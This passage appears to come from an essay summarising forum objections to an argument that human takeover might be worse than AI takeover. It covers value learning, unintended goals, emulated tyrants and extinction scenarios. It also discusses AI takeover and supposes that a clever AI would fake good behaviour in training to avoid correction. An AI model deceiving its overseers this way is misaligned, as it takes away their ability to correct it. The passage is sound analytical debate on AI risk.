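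Readers on LessWrong, a discussion forum, raised several objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evan Hubinger thought Davidson was right only if it is easy to give AI good values. He expected that to be fairly easy if developers mostly trained AI to predict text and then rewarded it a little for good behaviour. But he expected them to rely much more on rewarding results, as OpenAI had with its o1 model, and thought this would make it much harder to give AI good values. Davidson replied that he was asking how bad a takeover would be if it happened, not how likely it was. Hubinger answered that the difficulty of giving AI good values affects both.

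Another reader pointed out that AI systems trained with rewards often learn a different goal from the intended one. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead, because of a pattern in its training images. Someone replied that this is weak evidence of alien goals, since a ruler is still something people recognise. The reader accepted that an unintended goal is different from an alien one, but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand.

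Several readers doubted that good behaviour during training shows good values. A clever enough AI would behave well whatever it wanted, since behaving badly would get it corrected. An emulation could fake good behaviour too, but its makers would also have evidence from the original person's life, including many years before anyone thought of scanning them.

The dispute about extinction began much like the one between Barnett and Grilo. One reader argued that an AI is much more likely than a person to kill everyone. Another replied that conquerors have always needed other people's cooperation, and thought it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could easily have replaced anyone with AI. This second reader also expected rulers to find AI companions just as satisfying as human ones.

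They also disagreed about which outcomes are equally bad. The first reader thought a cruel regime was far better than extinction, because a later generation might change it. That is a good reason to prefer a mortal tyrant to an AI that kills everybody, but a much weaker one if the tyrant is an emulation, which would not die of old age and could keep restoring itself from a copy saved before it had any doubts.

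Someone else suggested that a dictator's cruelty would mostly affect people nearby and leave distant galaxies in peace, because power-hungry people rarely care about places they will never see. A critic replied that plenty of people have ugly opinions about how everyone should live, and that a true power-seeker would want the distant resources too. A tyrant with human limits might well lose interest in distant galaxies, but emulation would let the tyrant send copies to govern them.

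Davidson's view of AI character has probably aged faster than the rest of his argument. He called the assistants of early 2025 nicer, more honest and more selfless than people, but he warned that later ones would spend much more of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward efficient work whether or not the AI is kind.

A little evidence from 2026 is less favorable. Park and colleagues' digital twins, which ran on Claude Opus 5.5, were greedier than the people they imitated. The model was playing other people, so this does not directly test its own values. But misrepresenting people this way would be a serious fault in any system that had to decide on their behalf.
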